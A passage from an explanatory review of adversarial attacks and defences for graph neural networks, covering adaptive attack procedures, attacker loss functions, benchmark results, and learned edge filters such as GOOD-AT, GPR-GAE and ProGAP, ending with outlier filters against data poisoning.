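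The sample left out adversarial training because it needs a clean graph and because a poisoning attack on it would have to backpropagate through many simulated attacks for every training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues also considered adversarial training against link changes an unsolved problem, because the reported gains came from additional tricks. The seven defences tested are only 14% of those surveyed, so the results do not show that the other 42 fail. But the seven were chosen before the experiments, so they were not picked for their weaknesses.

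### Six steps to an adaptive attack

Their procedure for attacking a new defence has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence protects the model.
2. Try cheap attacks, such as altered graphs made for a similar model, or brute force.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defence, starting with a fast single-step version and moving on to projected gradient descent. For poisoning, take gradients through the training as well.
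4. If the gradients are useless, replace, adjust or switch off the part that causes the problem. Restore the full defence before measuring the damage.
5. Choose a loss that reflects the attacker's aim.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size and number of steps.

Some defences required more changes to the attack than others. An ordinary gradient attack was strong enough against RGCN, although poisoning required raising one numerical constant. Soft-Median-GDC required a change to how the attack computed distances. The network measures how far each neighbour lies from the median of its neighbourhood, so a node that is not yet a neighbour has no distance and no gradient. Measuring the distance to every node during the search gave each possible new link a gradient.

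An attack's starting point can matter a lot. A poisoning attack on GRAND, for example, tended to get stuck at a poor solution. Starting from changes that worked against a GCN did not help enough, but starting from changes that worked against ProGNN did. An evaluator who stopped before trying the ProGNN changes would have overestimated GRAND's robustness.

Tuning made a difference even to Metattack, a standard attack that simulates the defender's training. Adam, the usual optimiser for that simulation, nearly always weakened the attack, making it less effective than transferring the changes found by an evasion attack to the poisoning setting. Metattack was among the best poisoning attacks when it used plain gradient descent instead.

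### Choosing the attacker's loss

Many earlier attacks maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but doing so can favour a failed attack over a successful one. For one paper, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true topic. Suppose there are three topics. If the true topic has a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, the prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. If the true topic has 0.45 and one of the others has 0.55, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80.

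Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For attacks on a single paper, Mujkanovic and colleagues used such a loss, the logit margin, which is the network's pre-softmax score for the most likely wrong topic minus its pre-softmax score for the true one. The margin is positive when the prediction is wrong and negative when it is right.

If a global attack maximises the average margin, it may use its budget on papers that the network already misclassifies, making wrong predictions more confident without reducing accuracy. One solution is to apply tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, to each margin. Another is to use the difference between the two probabilities after softmax, which also has a limited range.

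For example, suppose there are two topics and the attacker can choose between two changes. One lowers the true topic's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 for a paper that the network already gets wrong, so accuracy stays the same. The other lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 for a paper that the network gets right, which makes the prediction wrong and reduces accuracy.

| Loss | Gain from the paper already wrong | Gain from the paper still right |
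|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 0.41 |
| Logit margin | 4.71 | 0.81 |
| Tanh of the logit margin | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Difference in probabilities | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Cross-entropy and the plain margin both favour the useless change. In the global attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues, the tanh margin and the difference in probabilities almost always did better than the alternatives.

### Meta-PGD

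For global poisoning, they also introduced a new attack, Meta-PGD, which combines Metattack's gradients with projected gradient descent. It keeps a matrix P of fractional changes to the links and updates it by

P ← P + α · ∇_P L_attack( f(A + P, X; θ(P)), y ),

where α is the step size and θ(P) is the set of weights that the defender would get by training on A + P. If the defender trains by plain gradient descent from initial weights θ₀, then

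θ(P) = θ₀ − η · Σₖ ∇_θ L_train( f(A + P, X; θₖ₋₁), y ),

where η is the training step size and the sum covers all the training steps. Changing one entry of P affects every one of those steps, and the gradient follows the effect through all of them. The projection onto the budget and the final sampling work as in ordinary projected gradient descent, with 100 sampled graphs.

Metattack flips one edge at a time, so an early mistake uses up part of the budget, whereas Meta-PGD adjusts all the changes together and can reverse an early choice. Starting Meta-PGD with P at zero sometimes caused problems, so Mujkanovic and colleagues also started it from changes found against other models. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case.

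### Measuring robustness

In their main experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested local and global attacks, each as both evasion and poisoning, on Cora ML and Citeseer. They repeated the experiments for five random splits of the data, each with 10% of the papers for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For local attacks, each split had 120 targets, 20 from each of six degree ranges between 1 and 25.

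Many defences did badly with their designers' settings. To avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to be more robust to adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on clean data. The tuning helped most defences considerably, though not GNNGuard. They tuned the baseline GCN in the same way so that it would be equally strong.

A global attack must use one altered graph for all test papers. At each budget, the researchers ran every attack, also tried the graphs made to attack other defences, and kept the graph that lowered accuracy the most. They then plotted the remaining accuracy against the budget to get a robustness curve.

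To reduce the curve to one number, they needed a point at which to stop, since accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. They used the accuracy of a network that ignores links and classifies each paper by its words alone. Once the attacked model does worse than that, the defender would be better off throwing the graph away. If c(b) is the accuracy at budget b, a is the accuracy of the network without links and b₀ is the budget at which c falls to a, the score is proportional to

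∫₀^b₀ ( c(b) − a ) db,

the area between the curve and the line at height a. After rescaling, a network that ignores links scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%.

Suppose the network without links is 60% accurate. One defence starts at 84% and falls in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 8%, so the area between its curve and the 60% line is ½ · 24 · 8 = 96. Another starts at 76% and reaches 60% at a budget of 12%, which gives ½ · 16 · 12 = 96. The second defence tolerates a larger attack but gets the same score because it is less accurate on clean data. For local attacks, the score is the area under the whole curve up to a budget of 200% of the target's degree, by which point nearly all targets have failed.

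### The results

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. The 40% refers to the score, not to percentage points of accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Its size varied widely, and the low-rank filter collapsed almost completely.

The gap would probably have been larger if the comparison had used the tests in a typical defence paper. For the global comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran all their attacks on a GCN and transferred the strongest one at each budget, whereas most papers transfer only Nettack or Metattack.

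Under global attack, almost half of the seven defences did worse than a plain GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as one. The defences that work mainly by identifying and removing false links, including both fixed filters, kept no meaningful advantage. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, which work mainly in other ways, kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their designers had reported.

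The results also depended on the graph. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. Defences that were more accurate on clean data also tended to be more robust, so there was no sign that defenders must trade accuracy for robustness. This weakens the case for filters whose designers accept lower accuracy on clean data in exchange for security.

The most effective changes to the graph differed between defences. Attacks on GNNGuard added links between papers with very similar features, presumably to get past its similarity check. Deleting links was more useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC than against the other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore doubt that any single altered graph could defeat every defence.

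### Altered graphs as a minimum test

They also tried each model's strongest global attacks on all the other models. In 15 of 16 comparisons on Cora ML, the attack built for a model did more damage to it than any attack built for another model, which is direct evidence that adapting the attack matters.

But some attacks transferred well, especially those built for ProGNN. For poisoning, combining attacks on RGCN and ProGNN was nearly as effective as the best available pair against every model, and adding attacks on a third model helped little. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. If any of these graphs removes a new defence's advantage, its designers know, without building their own attack, that the defence is not robust in the worst case.

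Passing this test proves much less. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the low-rank filter as an example. If someone invented it today and tested it on the collection without the graphs made specifically for it, it would partly pass, because the attack that breaks it is too unusual to turn up among attacks on other models. A fixed collection also becomes less informative if designers adjust their defences to do well on it.

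### Objections

The most common objection to such tests is that no real attacker knows the data, the model, its weights and the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that a defence that survives such an attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that a real one could find, which may spare the defender an arms race. Their transfer results strengthen this reply, since changes designed to beat one defence can sometimes seriously damage another. The injection attacks described earlier also got past similarity filters even though the attacker did not know the filters' thresholds. Still, the 40% figure measures the worst case and does not predict losses in practice.

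Another objection is that the graphs are too small. The single-seed experiment on the arXiv graph suggests that a cosine filter is still vulnerable on a larger graph, although its poisoning results came from transferred evasion attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues leave open whether the other defences would do better or worse on other graphs, and the differences between Cora ML and Citeseer make this hard to predict.

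The attackers put more work into breaking each defence than its designers put into testing it, which might also make the comparison seem unfair. Mujkanovic and colleagues answer that designers who claim robustness carry the burden of proof and should make a reasonable effort to break their own work. Half an hour on the Jaccard filter is a reasonable amount to ask. They also helped the defences somewhat by tuning them against the attacks. If unequal effort distorted the comparison with the GCN, it probably favoured the defences, since researchers had already spent years working on attacks against the GCN.

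It is harder to say whether counting changed links is a good measure of how noticeable an attack is. The limit on changed links is meant to keep a node's true class the same. A small enough change to a picture clearly leaves its subject unchanged, but graphs have no equally clear rule. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that the papers proposing the defences mostly used the same limit, so those defences failed under conditions their designers had chosen. The test was therefore not unfair to the defences, but it doesn't show which attacks a real defender would notice. This problem matters most for the largest local budgets, where an attacker may add eight false links to a paper that has four genuine ones, and less for global attacks that change a few per cent of all links.

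### Testing in 2026

Adaptive testing is still not standard for graph defences. The 2026 benchmark of Ngo and colleagues is far larger than the earlier study, with more than 453,000 training runs, seven attacks, nine defences and six graphs. It includes GARNET, the low-rank method of Deng and colleagues, and the Jaccard filter, which is tested only on graphs with high homophily. But almost all the attacks are transfer attacks, because Ngo and colleagues wanted to model a setting where neither side knows the other's method.

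The benchmark measures the share of initially correct targets that each network misclassifies after an attack. The table averages this share, in per cent, over all seven evasion and poisoning attacks on three citation graphs. For GCORN, which constrains the network's weights, and RUNG, which reduces the influence of suspicious links, the averages cover only two graphs because running them on the third took too long.

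| Defence | One flip per target | Five flips per target |
|---|---|---|
| RGCN | 28.76 | 55.57 |
| Jaccard filter | 24.76 | 50.89 |
| ElasticGNN | 23.35 | 43.88 |
| GCORN | 21.10 | 34.88 |
| GRAND | 20.33 | 40.92 |
| GARNET | 18.89 | 45.15 |
| RUNG | 18.75 | 33.21 |
| GNNGuard | 5.46 | 17.61 |

For an undefended GCN, the corresponding average with one flip is about 28.7%. The Jaccard filter therefore prevented about four errors per hundred targets, and RGCN prevented none. GNNGuard was by far the best defence in this test, but it kept no meaningful advantage over a GCN in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues. The two tests differ in their budgets and targets as well as in the attacker's knowledge, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adaptation. However, GNNGuard's lead comes from attacks that were not designed to choose links between similar nodes, and the adaptive attacks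 got past it by choosing such links.

The benchmark contains other signs that the transferred attacks were weak. Ngo and colleagues added a simple attack that uses no model. It links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample, or deletes one of the target's links. In 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended networks, this attack did more damage than any of the six sophisticated ones. Against GRAND, it was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests. If an almost random attack beats optimised ones, they were probably optimised against the wrong model.

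The choice of measure can also make a filter look better than it is. On Chameleon, a graph with low homophily, GNNGuard deleted every link, and its error rate under attack was zero at every budget. Since the benchmark counts only targets that the network classified correctly before the attack, a model that ignores the graph gets a perfect score however inaccurate it is. Such a model scores zero on the scale of Mujkanovic and colleagues.

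Ngo and colleagues ran an adaptive version of one attack, PRBCD, on two defences, RGCN and ElasticGNN, neither of which filters the graph before training. They describe the differences from the transferred version, which was built on a GCN, as marginal, but on Cora the adaptive version was clearly weaker against RGCN. With two flips per target in the evasion setting, it caused 49.3% of targets to be misclassified, compared with 58.0% for the transferred version. An attacker with access to the defence can always use the transferred attack instead, so the adaptive result should never be worse. The likely explanation is a poor search, which the later steps of the six-step procedure are meant to correct.

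*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RUNG, the runner-up in the table. RUNG compares features across each link and reduces or removes the influence of links where the difference is large. Earlier methods of this kind still let large differences pull the result away from its correct value. RUNG avoids this bias with a penalty that levels off as the difference grows. Because the benchmark tested RUNG only with attacks built on other models, its good result there does not show how it would fare against an attacker who keeps those differences small.

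## Filters that are trained to recognise bad edges

An attacker can get past the Jaccard filter by running the same check on each link before adding it. Some researchers have therefore replaced hand-written rules with filters that learn from examples what false links look like. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* that any single rule, such as low feature similarity, only partly describes how false links differ from genuine ones. An attacker who knows the rule only has to choose links that pass it. A trained filter might detect many differences at once, and links that resemble genuine ones in every respect should do little harm.

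An attacker can copy a trained filter as easily as a rule, and may be able to compute gradients through it. Some of the ten image detectors that Carlini and Wagner got past were trained networks. We therefore need evidence from attacks aimed at a trained filter to judge whether it is harder to evade than a rule.

### ProGNN

ProGNN, introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), learns a new graph, S, together with the classifier, but its criteria for a good graph are written by hand: S should have low rank, contain few links and join papers with similar features. The criteria came from observations of Metattack, which raised the rank of the graph and tended to join dissimilar papers. Deleting the false links from an attacked graph also lowered its rank faster than deleting genuine ones.

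ProGNN chooses S and the classifier's weights θ to minimise

‖S − Ã‖² + a · (sum of the entries of S) + b · (sum of the singular values of S) + c · (feature differences across the links of S) + d · L_train( f(S, X; θ), y ).

The first term keeps S close to Ã, the graph the defender received. The next three enforce the criteria, and the last is the ordinary training loss. The numbers a to d weight the terms.

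Training starts with S = Ã and alternates between updating the classifier and updating the graph. Every few rounds, the defender takes a gradient step on S, subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value and then another from each entry, and replaces any negative result with zero. In the earlier graph of seven papers, with a star of strength 2 and a separate pair of strength 1, subtracting 0.5 from each singular value reduces the star's links to a weight of 0.75 and the pair's link to 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 from each entry then leaves 0.65 and 0.4. ProGNN only weakens the pair's link, which truncation at rank 2 would delete, and later gradient steps can strengthen it again if it helps the classifier.

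The designers expected joint training to work better than cleaning the graph first and then training on it. An attacker tries to raise the classification loss, so adjusting the graph to lower that loss should undo some of the damage. Joint training performed better in their experiments.

### How attackers broke ProGNN

One theoretical insight was enough to break the low-rank filter, but Mujkanovic and colleagues needed several practical fixes to break ProGNN. They first attacked a trained ProGNN with projected gradient descent and used the altered graph for poisoning. They attacked several auxiliary models to avoid the dependence on the random seed described earlier.

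The penalty on singular values made these models slow to train. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped it from the auxiliary models, and the attack was no weaker. They also dropped it when computing gradients through the defender's training, because it is not differentiable. Some searches still ended at a poor solution, and restarting from random points helped. Meta-PGD also stalled quickly, so they started it from changes it had already found against a plain GCN. The attack needed all these measures together, and the final test used the complete ProGNN, including the penalty.

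Li and colleagues later tested all the defences on the published altered graphs and scored them on the same robustness scale, where a network that ignores links scores 0. On Cora, a GCN that lost no accuracy under attack would score 0.61. ProGNN had almost no advantage over an undefended GCN, even against poisoning that wasn't designed for it. It scored 0.17 against poisoning built for a GCN, where the GCN scored 0.15, and 0.12 against poisoning built for ProGNN, where the GCN scored 0.11.

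ProGNN's failure says little about learned criteria, because low rank and feature similarity were the same properties that the fixed filters had used.

### GOOD-AT

Li and colleagues' defence, GOOD-AT, also learns its criteria for bad edges. It trains detectors to recognise the attacker's edges as out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source than the genuine edges.

GOOD-AT first trains a GCN on the clean graph and freezes its weights, then attacks it with projected gradient descent up to 20 times. The attack samples its final changes at random, so each run gives a different graph. For each attacked graph, GOOD-AT trains a detector, a small two-layer network, to distinguish the added links from the original ones. The detector's input is the word lists of the two linked papers and the GCN's output for each paper. In use, GOOD-AT deletes every link that at least one detector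 flags and gives the remaining graph to the frozen GCN.

Li and colleagues trained a filter instead of using ordinary adversarial training because a paper's links help determine its class. If an attack replaces most of a paper's links with links to papers on another topic, adversarial training still teaches the model to predict the original class, which may no longer fit the evidence. A filter can also delete false links one by one, whereas an attack on a picture is mixed into every pixel.

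Using more detectors improved protection, but going beyond 20 did not help. When projected gradient descent changed 15% of the links in Cora, accuracy was 73.4% with five detectors and 76.8% with 20. Because any one detector can delete a link, wrong deletions could add up. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of genuine links, together they would delete about 18% of them. On the clean Cora graph, however, accuracy rose slightly, from 84.5% to 85.3%.

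GOOD-AT scored between 0.54 and 0.58 in the evasion setting on the altered graphs of Mujkanovic and colleagues, close to the maximum of 0.61. But these graphs are older than GOOD-AT, so none was designed to get past its detectors.

### Attacks aimed at GOOD-AT

Li and colleagues also built two adaptive attacks, both with full access to the detectors. The resampling attack runs the usual search and uses the detectors only at the end. It discards any sampled link that a detector flags and draws another, continuing until the budget is used up. The penalty attack adds the detectors' average score to the objective, which steers the search towards links that look genuine. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent.

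| Model and attack | 3% of links changed | 9% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary attack | 78.3 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| GOOD-AT, ordinary attack | 84.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| GOOD-AT, penalty attack | 82.9 | 80.5 | 78.6 |
| GOOD-AT, resampling attack | 82.6 | 79.4 | 76.5 |

At a budget of 15%, the better adaptive attack lowered GOOD-AT's accuracy by five points more than the ordinary attack did, but GOOD-AT was still ten points more accurate than the GCN. The five-point difference is uncertain because, in a separate test of different numbers of detectors, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors had an accuracy of only 76.8% under an ordinary attack with the same budget, about the same as under the adaptive attack here. The settings of the two tests must have differed.

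Both attacks also have weaknesses that a determined attacker could fix. The resampling attack ignores the detectors throughout its search for links, then has to fill its budget with whatever links are left. Excluding flagged links from the start, as the attacks on the Jaccard filter do, would let the search concentrate on the others.

The penalty attack penalises a link's average score across the detectors, but GOOD-AT deletes a link if any single score is too high. With a cut-off of 0.5, GOOD-AT deletes a link that scores 0.9 with one detector and 0.05 with the other 19, even though its average is only 0.09. It keeps a link that scores 0.3 with every detector, although the attack penalises that link three times as much. Penalising the highest score would match the defence better. Neither attack tries to make the detectors delete genuine links, although the detectors rely on GCN outputs that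 the attacker can influence.

Li and colleagues found that links able to pass the detectors also did little damage to an undefended GCN. They conjecture, without proof, that attackers generally face a trade-off between doing harm and avoiding detection.

If all the attacker's links pass GOOD-AT's detectors, the defended model is a GCN on the attacked graph, minus any genuine links the detectors delete. An attacker therefore needs links that pass the detectors and also fool a GCN. In the experiments, two simple searches found few such links, but many more may exist. This reasoning does not apply to every filter. The attack that broke the low-rank filter did almost no harm to a plain GCN, because the filter magnified the attacker's changes.

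### GPR-GAE: learning to repair a damaged graph

Lee and Park's filter, a purifier called GPR-GAE, is completely separate from the classifier. It uses neither topic labels nor the classifier's output, and learns only to repair graphs that the defender has damaged at random. The defender can then place it in front of any trained GNN.

Each training round damages the clean graph in three ways. On a graph with 1,000 links, it would

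1. add 1,500 links between random pairs of nodes,
2. delete 20% of the links, which removes 200 genuine and 300 false ones, and
3. give each remaining link a random weight, with the largest possible weight three times the smallest.

The purifier receives this graph, in which 60% of the links are false, and gives each link a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the scores of genuine links towards 1 and those of added links towards 0. This is much more damage than most attacks do, but it is random, so the purifier trains on a wide range of damaged graphs rather than the most harmful ones.

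To score a link, the purifier describes the surroundings of both nodes at several distances. It starts with H, a shortened version of the nodes' features, and computes eight lists for each node:

H_k = γ_k0 · H + γ_k1 · ĀH + γ_k2 · Ā²H + … + γ_kk · Āᵏ H, for k = 0 to 7.

Ā is the normalised adjacency matrix without links from nodes to themselves, so ĀᵐH collects features from m steps away. The purifier learns the coefficients γ, which can be negative. For example, a positive coefficient for two steps and negative ones for zero and one step give more weight to nodes two links away and less to the node itself and its direct neighbours.

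A small network combines the lists of both nodes into the link's score. Using these lists matters because an ordinary GCN mixes the features of the two nodes that a false link joins, which makes them look more alike and the link more plausible. When Lee and Park replaced the eight lists with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did badly, especially under attack.

### Repeated purification

The purifier, f, runs several times. If A⁽ᵗ⁾ is the graph after t steps, the next one is

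A⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = A⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · ( f(A⁽ᵗ⁾, X) − A⁽ᵗ⁾ ).

Lee and Park set α to 1, so each step replaces the old weights with the new scores. The process stops after five steps, or earlier if the graph has almost stopped changing. A suspicious link that loses weight in one step has less influence on the scores in the next, which can make it easier to recognise. The classifier receives the final fractional weights, with no threshold. In tests with transferred attacks, a version with one step and a threshold was slightly more accurate on clean data but lost more accuracy under attack.

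Lee and Park prove that the steps converge if f is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two graphs closer together by at least some fixed factor. To check whether it does, they added random links to test graphs, ran the purifier on 100 pairs of the altered graphs and measured the distance between the graphs in each pair before and after. The largest ratio of the new distance to the old was 0.40 on Cora and between 0.28 and 0.46 on the other graphs.

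These measurements, made with random links, cannot hold for a strong attack. If f shrank every distance to 0.40 of its size, five steps would shrink the difference between the clean graph and an attacked one to about 1% of what it was. The classifier would then receive nearly the same graph in both cases and lose almost no accuracy. But the next test shows that its accuracy falls considerably under a strong attack, so the attacker must be finding changes for which the contraction fails.

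### The adaptive test on Cora

Lee and Park attacked the purifier and classifier together, with full knowledge of both. They used PRBCD, the memory-saving form of projected gradient descent. The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora. GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, and its adversarially trained version was the strongest of the other defences.

| Model | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
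|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |

At the largest budget, the purifier raised the GCN's accuracy from 29.3% to 61.3% without lowering its accuracy on clean data. It gave similar results with three other classifiers. The attack did less damage when Lee and Park also limited the changes around each node in proportion to its degree. With this limit and a budget of 0.5, the GCN's accuracy was 72.5% with the purifier and 40.5% without it.

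Lee and Park calculate how many changes the attacker can make by adding up the degrees of the test nodes, dividing by two and multiplying by the budget. The test set holds 10% of Cora's 2,708 papers, which have about 3.9 links each on average, so a budget of 0.5 allows roughly 264 changes. This is about one for each test paper, or 5% of all the links in the graph.

Lee and Park also do not report the accuracy of a network that ignores links, a baseline needed to judge the 61.3%. In the injection tests of Chen and colleagues, such a network was 61.75% accurate on Cora. The data split was different, so the comparison is rough, but at the largest budget the purifier may do no better than ignoring the links. Its advantage is clearer at the smaller budgets.

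The test covers only evasion, where the attacker changes the graph after the defender has trained the purifier and the classifier on a clean one. Lee and Park made this setting stricter than Li and colleagues' main test by removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph. Otherwise a purifier could memorise the clean graph and delete any link that was not in it. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with the test nodes left out of the training graph, and GOOD-AT again did better than the other defences.

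### Were the attacks on GPR-GAE strong enough?

Lee and Park tuned their attack carefully, comparing eight loss functions and three sizes for the block of candidate links. They ran 400 search steps, then 100 more with a shrinking step size. The plain margin loss worked best against GPR-GAE, while the tanh margin worked better against other defences. They used the stronger loss against each defence, so GPR-GAE did not benefit from a loss chosen for other models.

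The final graph is f applied five times, so the attacker's gradient is a product of five derivatives, one for each step, and leaving any out would give a wrong direction. Lee and Park do not state whether the attack computed the gradient through every step. They mention that it had to store the purifier's internal values for every link, so the gradient went through at least part of the purifier. Cora is small and their GPU had 80 GB of memory, so they probably did not need to skip any steps.

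Even a correct gradient may be hard to use. If each purification step reduces small changes to 0.4 of their size, five steps reduce them to about 0.01, and the gradient shrinks with them. A search with a fixed step size may then barely move in the directions where the purifier works well. The small gradient could mean that the purifier is robust, or it could hide larger changes that the purifier fails to repair.

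Tests of image purifiers show how much measured robustness can depend on accurate gradients. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to a picture, then uses a trained network to remove the noise over many steps, ideally along with the attacker's changes. Robustness appeared high in early tests, which used approximate gradients because computing exact ones through so many steps takes a lot of memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradients more accurately, and the robustness figures fell. GPR-GAE should be easier to test properly, because it takes at most five steps and makes no random choices once trained.

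Lee and Park do not report trying random restarts, a warm start from changes that worked against another model, or a search without gradients. The attack on ProGNN needed both restarts and a warm start. The genetic algorithm of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, which beat PRBCD on other models, needs no derivatives, so an attacker could run it on GPR-GAE.

Another result from the same experiment shows that PRBCD can miss good attacks. Against an undefended graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, PRBCD reduced accuracy to 36.2% at a budget of 0.25. The version that also limits changes around each node reduced it further, to 29.5%. PRBCD could have made every change available to the limited version, so a perfect search would have done at least as well without the limits. The purified models showed no such clear reversal, but their figures came from the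 same search, which may have missed better attacks on them too.

The 61.3% is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack would probably lower it. It is still stronger evidence than the original results for the Jaccard and low-rank filters, because the attacker knew the defence and tuned the attack to it. The 32-point lead over a plain GCN is large, but a first adaptive test by a defence's designers can be far too optimistic, as it was for thermometer encoding.

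Lee and Park also ran adaptive attacks on Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, but not on the much larger arXiv graph, where storing the internal values for every link took too much memory. On arXiv they used only transferred attacks. They suggest that this difficulty could count as an advantage of the defence, but it is a weak one, because an attacker can save memory by recomputing values instead of storing them, or search without gradients.

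### ProGAP

GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE both need a clean copy of all or a large part of the graph they are meant to protect. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* with ProGAP, a purifier that is trained on one graph and then used on another.

ProGAP first trains an edge detector on a large source graph, such as the citation graph PubMed or a graph of products, using links added by projected gradient descent. The detector scores each link by combining the output of a small GCN-based network with the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. The defender then freezes the detector and transfers it to the target graph.

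Because the two graphs differ, ProGAP adjusts the target's features with learned vectors called prompts. It adds one prompt to nodes whose neighbours are mostly low-degree, and another to nodes whose neighbours mostly differ from their own neighbours, since attackers tend to exploit both kinds. Only the prompts and the final classifier need training on the target, so the method is fast. On PubMed it took 10.1 seconds, compared with 53.5 for GPR-GAE.

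In tests with three attacks that did not take the defences into account, ProGAP came first in 22 of 28 comparisons. These tests were also a check of GPR-GAE by other researchers, this time under poisoning. On Citeseer, with half of the edges changed by Metattack, a GCN was 41.2% accurate, GPR-GAE 65.0% and ProGAP, trained on PubMed, 69.7%. The attack barely lowered GPR-GAE's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 65.2% on the clean graph, eight points below the GCN's. Lee and Park had found that GPR-GAE lowered clean accuracy on Citeseer by only 0.3 points, so the size of this loss may depend on the training set-up.

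Xue and colleagues also report an adaptive test in which the attacker has access to the detector, the prompts and the classifier. In the evasion setting, accuracy on Cora was 59.0% for a GCN and 71.5% for ProGAP. Under poisoning, the figures were 59.7% and 72.1%.

But it is doubtful that the attacker used this knowledge. Xue and colleagues describe the attacks as "targeting classical defenses" and name a method from Mujkanovic and colleagues, but they do not state a budget or explain how the search dealt with ProGAP's detector. The low-rank filter's results also suggest that the attacks were not properly adapted to each defence. On Cora ML, the filter was 65.8% accurate under evasion, one point better than the GCN, whereas the adaptive attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues had made the same type of filter's accuracy collapse. A properly adapted attack should have come much closer to that result.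 On PubMed, even the plain GCN was still 82.4% accurate under attack, less than two points below its accuracy on the clean graph.

When Xue and colleagues removed the similarity score from ProGAP, its accuracy on Cora fell from 77.4% to 65.7% under Metattack with a budget of 25%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the kind of similarity check that attackers already know how to satisfy, which makes it the obvious place for a real adaptive attack to start.

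### What the filters learn from

The table lists the tests on Cora in which the attacker had, or was said to have, knowledge of the trained filter. Results in different rows are not comparable because the budgets and data splits differ.

| Defence | Setting | Attacker's knowledge | Defence | Plain GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGNN | Poisoning, range of budgets | Full; attack by other researchers | Score of 0.12 | Score of 0.15 |
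| GOOD-AT | Evasion, 15% of links | Full; attack by the designers | 76.5% | 66.4% |
| GPR-GAE | Evasion, about 5% of links | Full; attack by the designers | 61.3% | 29.3% |
| ProGAP | Evasion, budget not given | Full in the threat model, unclear in the test | 71.5% | 59.0% |

ProGNN is the only one of the four that other researchers attacked with methods built for it, and it kept no advantage under those attacks. It relied more on hand-written criteria than the other three, so its result may not apply to them.

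The three trained detectors may share another weakness, because each was trained on false links that were not chosen to fool it. GOOD-AT and ProGAP used links that an attacker would add to an undefended GCN, and GPR-GAE used random ones. On a citation graph with seven topics, most random links join papers on different topics with few words in common and no shared neighbours. Such training data contains few false links between papers that differ in topic but share words and neighbours, so an attacker can look for those. A defender could attack the finished filter, add the successful links to the training data and repeat, but the attacker could then search for links that fool the new filter.

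Poisoning adds a more basic problem, because the defender may have no clean graph to learn genuine links from. Li and colleagues use a separate defence against poisoning, adapted from earlier work that suggested such attacks were easy to neutralise. They found that existing poisoning attacks place nearly all their changes around the training papers. When Metattack changed 5% of Cora, only 0.8% of the links it changed joined two test papers, compared with 81% of the original links. Their defence cuts all links between training and test papers, uses a network that ignores links to predict the topics of some test papers, and trains the GCN on those predictions. It scored at least 0.45 on the altered Cora graphs, while the GCN scored 0.15 against the attack built for it.

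Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around this defence by spreading the changes over the whole graph. They argue that this would weaken the attack, and they tested the idea on an undefended GCN. With a budget of 10%, the GCN's accuracy was 71.6% under ordinary Metattack and 75.6% when the changes were spread out. The test did not measure the accuracy of their own defence under the spread-out attack.

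## Filters that discard suspicious training examples

A collection of emails or photographs has no edges, so a filter for such data removes whole training examples, which is known as data sanitization. The reasoning is similar to that for edge filters. A poisoned example that looked like the genuine ones would hardly change what the model learns, so a harmful one should stand out. The defender usually has no clean copy of the data and has to work out what is normal from a training set that already contains poisoned examples.

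### Five outlier filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters. Each gives every example a score, and the defender discards the examples with the highest scores in each class. For an example x with label y, the scores are:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | length of x − μ_y |
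| Slab | size of (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y) |
| Training loss | loss on (x, y) of a model trained on all the data |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |
| Low-rank reconstruction | length of x − VVᵀx |

μ_y is the average of all examples with label y, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between μ₊ and μ₋. V contains the strongest singular vectors of the data, so the last filter measures how much of an example lies outside the few directions that describe most of the data. This filter uses the same decomposition as the low-rank graph filter but deletes examples instead of rewriting them.

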